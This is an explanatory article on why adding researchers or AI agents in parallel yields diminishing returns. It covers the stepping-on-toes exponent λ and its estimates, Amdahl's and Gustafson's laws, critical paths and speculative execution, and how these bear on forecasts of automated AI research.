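# Serial dependence and diminishing returns to massively parallel research

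## What it means to do research in parallel

Research is parallel when many people or machines work on the same problem at the same time. Suppose one group of 100 researchers works on a problem for a year without a day off, and another group of 36,500 works on the same problem for a single day. Both groups put in 36,500 person-days, but they would not get equally far, partly because the second group could not finish an experiment that takes a week to run.

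*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the production of ordinary goods. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, because the second half can do exactly what the first half does. In research, a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only to the extent that they can split the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time, and combine the results.

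The speedup from a larger group is the time the smaller group needs divided by the time the larger group needs to get equally far. Suppose 36,500 researchers take 73 days to get as far as 100 researchers get in a year. The larger group has 365 times as many people, and the speedup is five. Returns to parallel effort are diminishing when the speedup grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Economists often describe this relation with a single exponent, λ, called the stepping-on-toes parameter. It equals 1 when the pace of research rises in proportion to simultaneous effort and is below 1 when returns diminish.

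### Why the question matters now

No laboratory can hire 36,500 scientists for a day, but a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, and a new copy doesn't need years of schooling. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, guessed that the people behind the biggest innovations in AI might number only in the double digits. A company whose AI systems were as good as those people could run thousands or millions of them.

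AI systems already do part of this work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the AI company Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, added that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the output.

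Thirty thousand is nearly the size of the larger group in the example, but Anthropic plainly did not make a year's progress every day. The best outside estimate of its actual progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

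These two numbers together do not measure diminishing returns. An agent is not equivalent to a researcher, and a count of agents does not measure how useful their work is. For example, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure adds up how long the agents ran and does not convert their work into human terms.

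Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates as AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Trammell sets out the simplest version. Once AI can do all of AI research, better methods let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, those researchers find still better methods, and so on. The standard growth models behind such forecasts assume that each doubling of researchers raises the pace of research by the same proportion, however many are already at work. Trammell thinks this assumption is implausible. If the returns to extra researchers fall quickly enough, this feedback loop slows down.

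### Experiments and the computing power they use

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the program scores well on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. In a typical experiment, a researcher changes one thing about how a model is built or trained, such as the network design, the mix of data or the size of the steps, and compares the trained model's score with that of a model trained without the change. Much AI research consists of running many such experiments.

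Every such experiment occupies chips for minutes, days or weeks. Experiment compute is the computing power available for running research experiments, as distinct from the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the two, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets AI reach the same performance with less computing power. Two separate analyses of progress since the language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019 estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 each year. At a factor of 1.6, a model that needed 1,000 chip-hours to train would need about 100 after five years.

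The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Every run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and every record is published. Between May 2024 and March 2026, by METR's count, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Since the chips stay the same, a shorter run uses less computation, so each record is a small piece of algorithmic progress. Some of this progress has carried over to much larger models. The third record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters during training, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human contributor. As METR warns, the competition is still very different from research on the largest models, because the competition's model has 124 million parameters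 and what helps at that size may not help at a hundred billion.

### Four causes of diminishing returns

Four separate things hold back a large group that works all at once: serial dependence, duplication, coordination overhead and shared inputs.

Serial dependence is the need to have one result before the next step can be chosen or begun. A researcher with an idea for a new training rule, for example, cannot sensibly fine-tune the rule until a first run has shown that it works at all. The same need arises inside a single training run, where each adjustment of the parameters starts from the values that the previous adjustment left behind. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side. To shorten any one of them, Trammell argues, takes a technical advance such as faster chips. (Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit that the indivisible part of a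 job places on the speedup.)

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the daily work of research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. It reports an internal Anthropic test of such decisions at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better judgment should mean fewer wasted steps, but researchers would still have to wait for the result of each step.

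Researchers have to choose which experiments to try, and they choose well only when they know how earlier attempts turned out. They can't avoid waiting for those results by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best, because there are too many. Trammell works through the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and storing them with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

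Duplication is effort spent finding what another worker finds at about the same time. If two teams work out the same algorithm in the same week, their combined effort produces only one new algorithm. Some duplication happens by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising ideas, and 1,000 researchers each pick one at random and spend the day on it. On average they cover about 632 of the ideas, because many researchers pick an idea that someone else has also picked. With 2,000 researchers the number rises to about 865, so the second thousand add only about 233. Real researchers overlap more than this, because they have read the same papers and tend to find the same ideas attractive.

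Duplicated failures are hard to see. The NanoGPT speedrun publishes every record, but METR notes that the list omits ideas that did not work. Ten contributors could each have spent a weekend on the same bad idea, and the published history would not show it.

Coordination overhead is time spent dividing work, informing others and merging results. For the 1,000 ideas, a list that assigned one idea to each researcher would end the duplication, but somebody would have to draw it up, and everybody would have to read it and keep it up to date. This overhead is already visible where people work with many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and building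 these tools is also coordination work. AI researchers may need less coordination among themselves because they can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from that.

Shared inputs are resources that everyone in a group draws on and that do not grow when the group does. In AI research the main one is experiment compute. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a day is limited to that number whether it employs 100 researchers or 36,500. The larger staff can still help by choosing experiments more carefully and wasting fewer of them on faulty code, but only up to a point. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is of no use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.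 Davidson, who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to it.

METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's current acceleration is due to AI. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. Tadepalli objects that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. On Tadepalli's calculation, the share due to AI then falls below half. Help from AI and computing power for research probably grew together, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

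The remedies also differ. Buying twice as many chips relieves the shortage of compute for experiments, but a week-long run still takes a week. A perfect shared record of what everyone has tried would prevent a lot of duplication but wouldn't add any chips.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Research can also slow down because the easy discoveries come first. This is separate from the four causes above, though people often confuse them because both look like more effort for less progress. A researcher working alone in a field for forty years would not duplicate anyone's work, coordinate with anyone or share equipment, but could still find the fourth decade harder than the first because the simple ideas would be gone.

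The NanoGPT speedrun has probably gone through something similar. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Most of the first 20 adopted or adapted existing techniques, and only one, Muon, was an invention. Among the later records, a third were inventions. Yet all the inventions together made training only 1.6 times as fast, compared with 6.7 times for the techniques that contributors simply imported. Contributors used the ready-made improvements first, then increasingly had to think of their own. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody recorded how many hours went into each record.

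Diminishing returns to parallel effort are different from ideas getting harder to find. The first concerns how the pace of research changes when more people work at once from the same state of knowledge, while the second concerns how the pace changes as knowledge advances and the number of people stays the same. The two groups at the start of this section begin with the same knowledge and aim for the same discoveries, so they face equally hard ideas. If the 36,500 people make less progress in their day than the hundred make in their year, the difficulty of the ideas cannot be the reason.

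Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with historical data. In most fields the number of researchers has grown while knowledge has advanced, so a fall in progress per researcher could come from either change. Trammell therefore proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same period, and measuring how far each population gets. The results would show when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools move that point. In April 2026, METR found no public evidence of anyone running agents on this kind of task at large scale.

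## The stepping-on-toes parameter and its estimates

An experiment like the one Trammell proposes would measure λ, the stepping-on-toes parameter. The parameter comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and that forecasters of AI progress have since adopted:

dA/dt = a · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually think of as the stock of useful ideas. In AI forecasts, it is the quality of AI software, which doubles when, for example, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises at a given moment. R is the research effort at that moment, measured in researchers or money, and a is a constant.

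The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is a · R^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the group's yearly percentage improvement falls by half once technology is four times as advanced.

The exponent λ determines how much the pace of progress changes when R changes and A stays fixed. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, and doubling the researchers raises the pace by only 41%. At λ = 0, extra researchers don't speed up progress at all.

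In the earlier example of 100 and 36,500 researchers, a group 365 times as large was five times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.27.

Small differences in λ matter a great deal when the increase in effort is large. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and a co-author, considers an AI system that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times as much thinking. If all of it counts as extra research effort and nothing else limits progress, progress runs about 4 times faster at λ = 0.2, 30 times faster at λ = 0.5 and 117 times faster at λ = 0.7. A year's progress would then take about three months, twelve days or three days, respectively.

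The parameter gets its name from *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999), which describes a "stepping on toes effect" in research. Jones and Williams attribute the effect to accidental duplication and to patent races, in which several companies knowingly pursue the same invention because only the winner gets the patent.

A company deciding whether to hire another researcher has little reason to care about duplication, because most of the loss falls on other companies. Jones and Williams calculate that if companies took this loss into account, the share of the economy's output that goes to research would fall by a fraction of 1 − λ, other things being equal, or by half if λ = 0.5.

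Jones and Williams meant λ to account for duplication, but an estimate of λ from real data can also reflect other losses. Large groups may lose time to coordination or run short of equipment, and these losses lower the estimate if the economist's equation has no separate term for them.

### Why steady growth does not reveal λ

Historical data rarely show the effect of λ alone, because research effort and knowledge have usually grown together. In the United States, for example, research spending has risen by a few percent a year for decades, while productivity has grown at a fairly steady rate.

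Steady growth gives economists only one equation for two unknowns. The growth rate of technology is a · R^λ / A^β, so if that rate is constant, R^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast. This means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology:

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

The right-hand side contains everything that the data provide. They reveal the ratio of λ to β but neither number separately.

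By Jones and Williams's figures, research spending by American industry grew by about 3.5% a year between 1957 and 1997, after inflation. In one version of their model, the stock of ideas grew by about 6.4% a year, so the ratio is about 1.84. Every pair of values with that ratio fits the historical growth rates equally well. The table lists four such pairs and the predicted immediate effect of 900 times the research effort under each.

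| λ | β | Increase in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.136 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.271 | 30 times |
| 0.75 | 0.407 | 164 times |
| 1 | 0.543 | 900 times |

At λ = 0.25, researchers get in each other's way a lot, but ideas become harder to find only slowly. At λ = 1, researchers never get in each other's way, and ideas become harder to find four times as quickly. The two growth rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a sudden, large increase in the number of researchers would have very different effects in each.

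For some purposes, it is enough to know the ratio of λ to β. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their number rises in proportion to the quality of their software. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. This is why much of the work on a possible intelligence explosion concerns the ratio.

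Data on AI have the same limitation, since even a perfect measurement of the ratio would not determine λ. Forethought regards the research group Epoch AI's study of computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, as the best evidence on the ratio. In the study, each doubling of the number of researchers coincided with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Forethought adjusts this figure up and down for several differences between computer vision and a future software intelligence explosion, relying partly on guesswork, and arrives at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

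### Estimates from human research

Economists can get more information by comparing industries or countries that do different amounts of research at the same time. If these industries or countries draw on roughly the same stock of knowledge, differences in their progress should reflect differences in effort more than differences in how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

Jones and Williams use the results of such comparisons between industries. Other economists had estimated the return on research, meaning how much faster an industry's productivity grows for each extra percentage point of output that it spends on research. In Jones's equation, 1% more research effort raises the pace of progress by about λ percent. It follows that

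λ = return on research × research share of output / productivity growth

Jones and Williams use deliberately low figures of 30% for the return and 2.2% for the research share. With productivity growing by 1.25% a year, these give a λ of about 0.5, which they treat as a plausible lower bound. The 2.2% counts only research by industry. Including government research raises the share to 3.1% and λ to 0.74.

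This estimate is only as reliable as the estimated return, which is hard to measure. For example, productive industries may be able to afford more research, so a link between research and productivity growth does not prove that the research caused the growth. As a precaution, Jones and Williams report their results for values of λ from zero to one. They also mention a much lower estimate of about 0.2 by the economist Sam Kortum, but doubt it, partly because it relies on patents. The number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, which makes it a questionable measure of progress.

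More recent evidence nevertheless points to a value near Kortum's. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, collected estimates from earlier studies of how the production of new knowledge responds to the resources put into it, and used a meta-regression to test which features of a study went with higher or lower estimates. The average estimate was around 0.2. At that value, research effort must rise 32-fold to double the pace of progress.

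Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, accounted for links between countries, or used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. They tended to be lower in studies that measured research effort by total population or included only rich countries.

Some of this may be due to poor measurement. Most people are not researchers, so a country's population is a crude indicator of its research effort, and random errors in measuring effort generally make the effect of effort look smaller than it is. Instrumental variables can correct for such errors, which would explain why studies that use them find higher values. If so, the true λ in these countries is probably above 0.2, by an unknown amount.

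Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others. The average published estimate may therefore differ from the average of all estimates economists have made.

Whether λ is 0.2 or 0.5 matters for policy as well as for AI. In one typical version of Jones and Williams's model, the economy does very slightly too much research if λ is 0.25, but should do about 1.7 times as much as it does if λ is 0.5.

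A value of 0.2 also has odd implications if it holds for groups of every size. A thousand researchers would get no more done than a single researcher of the same ability who worked four times as fast. That is hard to believe of a large AI company. It is easier to believe that going from 100 researchers to 1,000 makes the company only 1.6 times as fast, which is what the same λ implies for a tenfold increase. The exponent may well be lower for large groups than for small ones, in which case an estimate from one range of sizes is a poor guide to another. (Trammell goes further and argues that the pace of progress has a ceiling at any given time, which no constant λ above zero allows.)

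### The values that AI forecasters use

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly chosen higher values than Sequeira and Neves's average, but they apply the exponent to different things, so their values are not directly comparable.

Forethought sets λ, the stepping-on-toes parameter, at 0.6. It also assumes that thinking accounts for half of software progress and experimental compute for the other half, giving a combined exponent of 0.3. Doubling the number of AI researchers while holding experimental compute fixed would therefore make software progress about 23% faster. Forethought is unsure of the exponent and lets it range from 0.15 to 0.6. If thinking always accounted for half of progress, the top of that range would require a λ of 1.2, so the range makes sense only if it reflects uncertainty about both assumptions.

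Forethought also treats thinking speed differently from the number of copies when it estimates the initial effect of its 900-fold increase. Thirty times as many copies make progress 2.8 times faster. Thirty times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times faster, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work, and λ therefore does not apply. Together these give a speedup of about 15. Had Forethought counted the faster thinking as extra copies, the speedup would have been about 8. (Forethought does use a median of 8 in its simulations, but it chose that number to be conservative after comparing several methods.)

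λ has less influence on Forethought's forecast than one might expect, because whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio and not on λ alone. λ affects how quickly it accelerates. Suppose the ratio is 2.5. With a combined exponent of 0.3, software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles. With 0.6 it has to double about three times, and with 0.15 about eleven times.

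The simulations sample the ratio and the combined exponent independently. A high λ therefore comes with a high β, which keeps the ratio consistent with the evidence. Forethought defends this choice by saying that its best evidence is about the ratio.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model applies an exponent of about 0.5 only to coding labour, which it treats separately from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Quadrupling coding labour therefore roughly doubles its effective amount, which the model then combines with compute for experiments. The group writes that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

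In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that coding labour will have increased 32-fold when AI can fully automate coding, in the model's median case. With an exponent of 0.5, this is equivalent to slightly less than a sixfold increase. The main changes in the update concern how the model predicts the date of full automation, how long new models take to train, and how quickly research taste improves. The group describes no change to the exponent on coding labour. However, one of the forecasters manually adjusted for serial bottlenecks that the model might miss. In a quarter of that forecaster's simulations, the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes at least six months.

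Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a lower exponent on labour, between about 0.1 and 0.35. Like Forethought's 0.3, this exponent combines the diminishing returns to extra workers with the importance of labour relative to compute, so it is not an estimate of λ. The two forecasts are therefore closer than comparing Kwa's exponent with Forethought's 0.6 would suggest. With 900 times the labour and the same compute, Kwa's range gives a speedup of 2 to 11 times, while Forethought's combined exponent gives about 8.

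Kwa describes these values as educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on asking around. Forecasters borrow values from each other in this way, so agreement between their models is weak evidence that the values are right. The choice of values has little effect on Kwa's main result, the date by which AI will have automated 99% of AI research. Labour and compute both grow quickly in this model, so progress is fast whichever is weighted more heavily.

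### Rising wages, weaker recruits and AI copies

Davidson argues that spending data make the penalty for parallel research look larger than it is. When a field gets much more money, salaries rise, so part of the money pays the same people more without buying more research. The average quality of researchers may also fall as the field grows, because the most capable people tend to be there already.

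If spending on a field rises tenfold while salaries double, the field has only five times as many researchers. If the true λ is 0.6, progress becomes 2.6 times faster, but an economist who looks only at the tenfold rise in spending would put λ at 0.42. If the new recruits are also weaker, so that five times as many people do only four times as much useful work, the estimate falls to 0.36. Sequeira and Neves find that studies which measure effort by labour tend to produce higher estimates. This fits the argument, although counting researchers corrects for salaries but not for quality.

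Neither problem arises when a company adds copies of an AI system, because the copies don't earn salaries and the thousandth is as capable as the first. Davidson therefore expects a smaller penalty for AI researchers than the human data suggest, but concedes that the penalty in an earlier Davidson model might still have been too small. Forecasters have to count the copies, or the computing power they use, instead of the money spent on them, because the price of chips can rise, just as salaries do, if many companies want to run more copies at once.

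Copies of an AI system within one company also have no reason to race each other for a patent, which would remove one of Jones and Williams's two causes of duplication within the company but not between rivals. Accidental duplication could get worse, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. Estimates of λ from human research could therefore be too high or too low for AI, and correcting for salaries and quality removes only the errors that make λ look too low.

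Davidson adds that a severe penalty would make AI more valuable in one respect, because a company could use its chips to run a few copies very fast instead of many copies at ordinary speed. At λ = 0.2, thirty copies at ordinary speed get about twice as much done as one copy, whereas a single copy thinking thirty times as fast could get up to thirty times as much done. It would reach thirty only if research consisted entirely of thinking, since a faster copy still has to wait for experiments to finish.

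## Serial dependence: critical paths and Amdahl's law

We can see how much serial dependence limits a large group by drawing a research programme as a network of steps, with an arrow from step A to step B if B cannot start until A has finished.

Suppose a laboratory wants to develop a new training rule. The programme has five parts, and each part needs the results of the part before it:

- writing the code (2 days)
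- 30 small experiments that try out different versions (1 day each)
- comparing the results and choosing a version (1 day)
- 20 larger experiments that fine-tune the chosen version (3 days each)
- a full-scale training run with the best settings (7 days)

A worker here is a researcher with enough chips to run one experiment at a time. The total work, W, is the time one worker would need to do everything, or 2 + 30 + 1 + 60 + 7 = 100 days. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and D is its length. Experiments of the same kind can run side by side, so the critical path includes only one small experiment and one larger one, and D is 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 7 = 14 days.

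A group of N workers can do at most N days' work per day, so it needs at least W/N days. It also needs at least D days, however large it is. The minimum is therefore

max(W/N, D)

Five workers need at least 20 days, while a hundred or even a million need at least 14. The speedup cannot exceed W/D, which is about 7 in this programme.

A group can always get fairly close to this minimum. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved this in 1974 for computer processors. The proof assumes that every operation takes one unit of time and that communication takes none. Suppose unlimited processors would finish a computation in D stages. If a stage contains w operations, N processors can do it in w/N units of time, rounded up, which is at most (w + N − 1)/N. Adding up all the stages gives a total of at most

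D + (W − D)/N

This is less than W/N + D, which is never more than twice the minimum. In research, a three-day experiment counts as a chain of three one-day operations. Ten workers could then finish the example programme in at most 22.6 days.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law expresses a similar limit with a single number. It divides the work into a share s that only one worker at a time can do and a remainder that any number of workers can split perfectly. If one worker needs one unit of time for everything, N workers need s + (1 − s)/N, so

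speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s. With s at 10%, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast.

Writing the code, choosing a version and doing the final run take 10 of the 100 days in the example, so s is 10%. The table compares the two approaches, in days.

| Workers | Minimum, max(W/N, D) | Brent's upper limit | Amdahl's law | Shortest possible schedule |
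|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 31.2 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 14 | 22.6 | 19 | 19 |
| 30 | 14 | 16.9 | 13 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 14 |

Amdahl's law is exactly right for five or ten workers but too optimistic for 30 or more. It assumes that three workers could finish a three-day experiment in one day, which they can't, so the critical path gives a more accurate limit for large groups.

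Amdahl (1967) made the original argument without equations. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought programmers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Parallel machines could therefore be at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones. Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. The equivalent for a laboratory would be to shorten its experiments as well as run more of them.

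The limit is severe for very large groups. Even if only one ten-thousandth of the work is serial, a million workers are less than 10,000 times as fast as one.

Amdahl's law also gives a reason to expect a lower λ, the stepping-on-toes parameter, in large groups than in small ones. With s at 10%, adding 1% more workers raises the pace by about 0.5% in a group of nine, but by only 0.08% in a group of a hundred. (The law limits one programme of fixed size, whereas Trammell's ceiling applies to research as a whole.)

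### Larger problems instead of faster answers

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with more processors usually take on a larger problem instead of solving the same one faster. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

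It achieved them by making the simulations larger. Loading a program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, so the serial part stayed the same while the parallel part grew. Gustafson compared the time that the parallel machine took with the time that a single processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

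scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′

With 1,000 workers, the laboratory in the example could try 1,000 versions of its training rule and then run 1,000 larger experiments, still in 14 days. One worker would need 4,010 days to do the same work, so the scaled speedup is 286. Gustafson's formula gives the same number with 10 of the 14 days serial.

The laboratory would still have to wait 14 days for its new training rule. The rule would probably be better, since the laboratory could choose from 1,000 versions instead of 30, but there is no reason to expect 40 times the work to make it 40 times as good.

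Gustafson's reply therefore holds for research when the additional work is valuable in itself. A group testing 10,000 chemicals for toxicity gets useful information from each test, and a hundred laboratories can study a hundred diseases at once. The reply does not hold when researchers want one particular result sooner, or need that result before they can ask the next question. AI research is a mixture of these cases, since a company can look for better data, better network designs and better training rules at the same time, but a discovery about one may change what is worth trying in the others.

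Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a similar distinction for work that people direct and AI agents carry out. In Liang's model, the share of decisions that require human judgment takes the place of s. Adding agents lets people handle more routine problems in the same time but does not speed up exploration of new ones. This conclusion assumes that new kinds of decisions need a person. The model does not cover AI systems that set their own goals, which could remove the wait for human judgment without removing the wait for experiments.

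### Starting the next step before the result is in

A large group can try to avoid waiting for a result by starting the follow-up to every possible outcome in advance. When the result arrives, the group keeps the follow-up that fits and discards the rest. Computer engineers call this speculative execution.

Suppose every experiment has b possible outcomes and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Working d steps ahead then means running about b^d branches. With three outcomes (the change helps, hurts or makes no clear difference), five steps ahead takes 243 branches and ten steps takes 59,049. A million workers could run every branch of a 13-step programme at once and finish it in the time of a single step, but a 14th step would require about 2.4 million workers. If each experiment had ten possible outcomes, a million workers could cover only six steps. The speedup grows only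 with the logarithm of the number of workers.

Even these figures assume that a follow-up needs only the earlier experiment's outcome. But a later stage of training often starts from the parameters an earlier stage produced, and nobody can prepare for every value that billions of parameters might take.

Processor designers have the same problem, because which instruction comes next often depends on a value that the processor has not yet computed. According to Smotherman's *Eager Execution / Dual Path / Multiple Path*, Riseman and Foster showed in 1972 that following both possibilities every time could make programs much faster. This has been too expensive to build, so commercial processors predict one possibility and follow only that one. *Multipath Execution* evaluated a compromise in which the processor follows several paths at once and estimates how likely each prediction is to be wrong.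 Following four paths made a standard set of programs 14.4% faster on average than following one, and the largest gain was 30%.

Researchers can also guess the most likely result of a step and start the next step before the result is in. If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, a group that can work any number of steps ahead completes an average of 1/(1 − p) steps in the time of one. That is two steps if half the guesses are right and ten if 90% are.

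Engineers have begun to build such guessing into AI agents. In *Speculative Actions* (2025), a second program guesses several possible next actions and starts them while the agent waits for the real result. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes two limits on how far an agent can run ahead. Work that relies on a wrong prediction is lost, and a step that needs the actual output of an earlier step must wait for it.

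This method works especially poorly for experiments. *AOSpec* (2026) notes that a model can often use what it has already read to predict the result of comparing two files, but that the measurements from a training run can be learned only by doing the run. Accuracy also falls sharply when the system tries to predict several steps ahead. If researchers could predict an experiment's result with 90% confidence, they would usually learn little from running it.

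### How long the steps take in AI research

The length of a critical path depends on how many steps it has and how long each one takes. In several accounts of autonomous research runs from 2026, steps took between minutes and most of a day.

AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, popularized very short steps. A language model repeatedly edits a training script, runs a five-minute experiment on one chip, and keeps the change if the score improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two parts of Amazon's book recommendations. A step took 6 to 52 minutes in one part and 9 to 19 hours in the other, which trained on far more computing power. The project lasted twelve weeks, enough time for only about 105 to 225 of the longer steps in a row.

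In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used agents at Meta to improve a model that ranks search suggestions. The first version of their system tested one change at a time, and the hours-long wait for each result became the main limit on the number of experiments. The second version usually tested seven changes per round, alongside a control run that measured random variation. It completed 1,097 tests of changes in 31 days, but only 131 rounds, or one every 5.7 hours.

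The completed runs total about 5,000 hours. Running them one after another would have taken about seven months, so running them in parallel made the project roughly seven times as fast. More chips would have allowed more tests per round, and theories of batched search describe how far that can reduce the number of rounds. But the median run took 3.5 hours, so 131 rounds would have taken about 19 days even with unlimited chips.

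The first step can take much longer than later ones. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), setting up a task and getting a first score took a median of 2.5 hours, and the slowest tenth of cases took 15 hours or more. Later repair rounds took a median of 46 minutes.

Agents can spend most of their time waiting for jobs to finish. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 104 hours to turn a small base model, which only predicts text, into a general assistant. The agents waited 87% of the time and worked for about 9%, so agents that worked instantly would have saved at most about a tenth of the time. A typical turn of an agent's work lasted four seconds, while a reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes.

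In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent test about a hundred ideas for an image-recognition model over ten weeks. The median run lasted 2.5 hours and the longest six days. The agent ran one experiment at a time because Safdar and Saadeldin wanted to know exactly what each change did and thought parallel experiments would make failures harder to diagnose.

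The share of time that goes to experiments varies with the task. Agents that wrote whole research papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) took 4 to 13 hours per paper on average, and the experiment stage took 67% to 83% of that time. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where simulations took less than a minute, the research agent's reading, planning and editing took 41% of the time.

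None of these percentages is the s in Amdahl's law, because an agent waiting for one experiment can often start another, as the agents in *Athanor* did. Their jobs occupied the chips 93% of the time, which suggests that more chips would have let them run more experiments at once. A high share of waiting shows that experiments are slow compared with thinking, but each experiment need not depend on the one before.

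Finding the critical path also requires knowing how many steps must happen in sequence. The final model in *Athanor* gives a partial answer. It went through fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, averaging with other agents' models, and further training on its own best answers. Each stage started from models the previous one had produced, so even someone who knew the whole recipe would have had to carry out the stages in order. The agents did not know the recipe, and they ran 500 jobs in all. Better prior knowledge can therefore shorten a critical path by removing steps that serve only to find out what to do next.

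A year has room for about 2,200 consecutive four-hour steps. It is unclear whether this tightly limits algorithmic progress, because none of these accounts measures how many dependent steps a year's progress takes. The NanoGPT speedrun's 77 record runs would take less than 60 hours back to back, but the records took almost two years to set. Contributors also ran many unpublished experiments, but with runs this short, the time to think of and test new ideas probably mattered more than the length of any one run.

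### Problems that resist parallel computation

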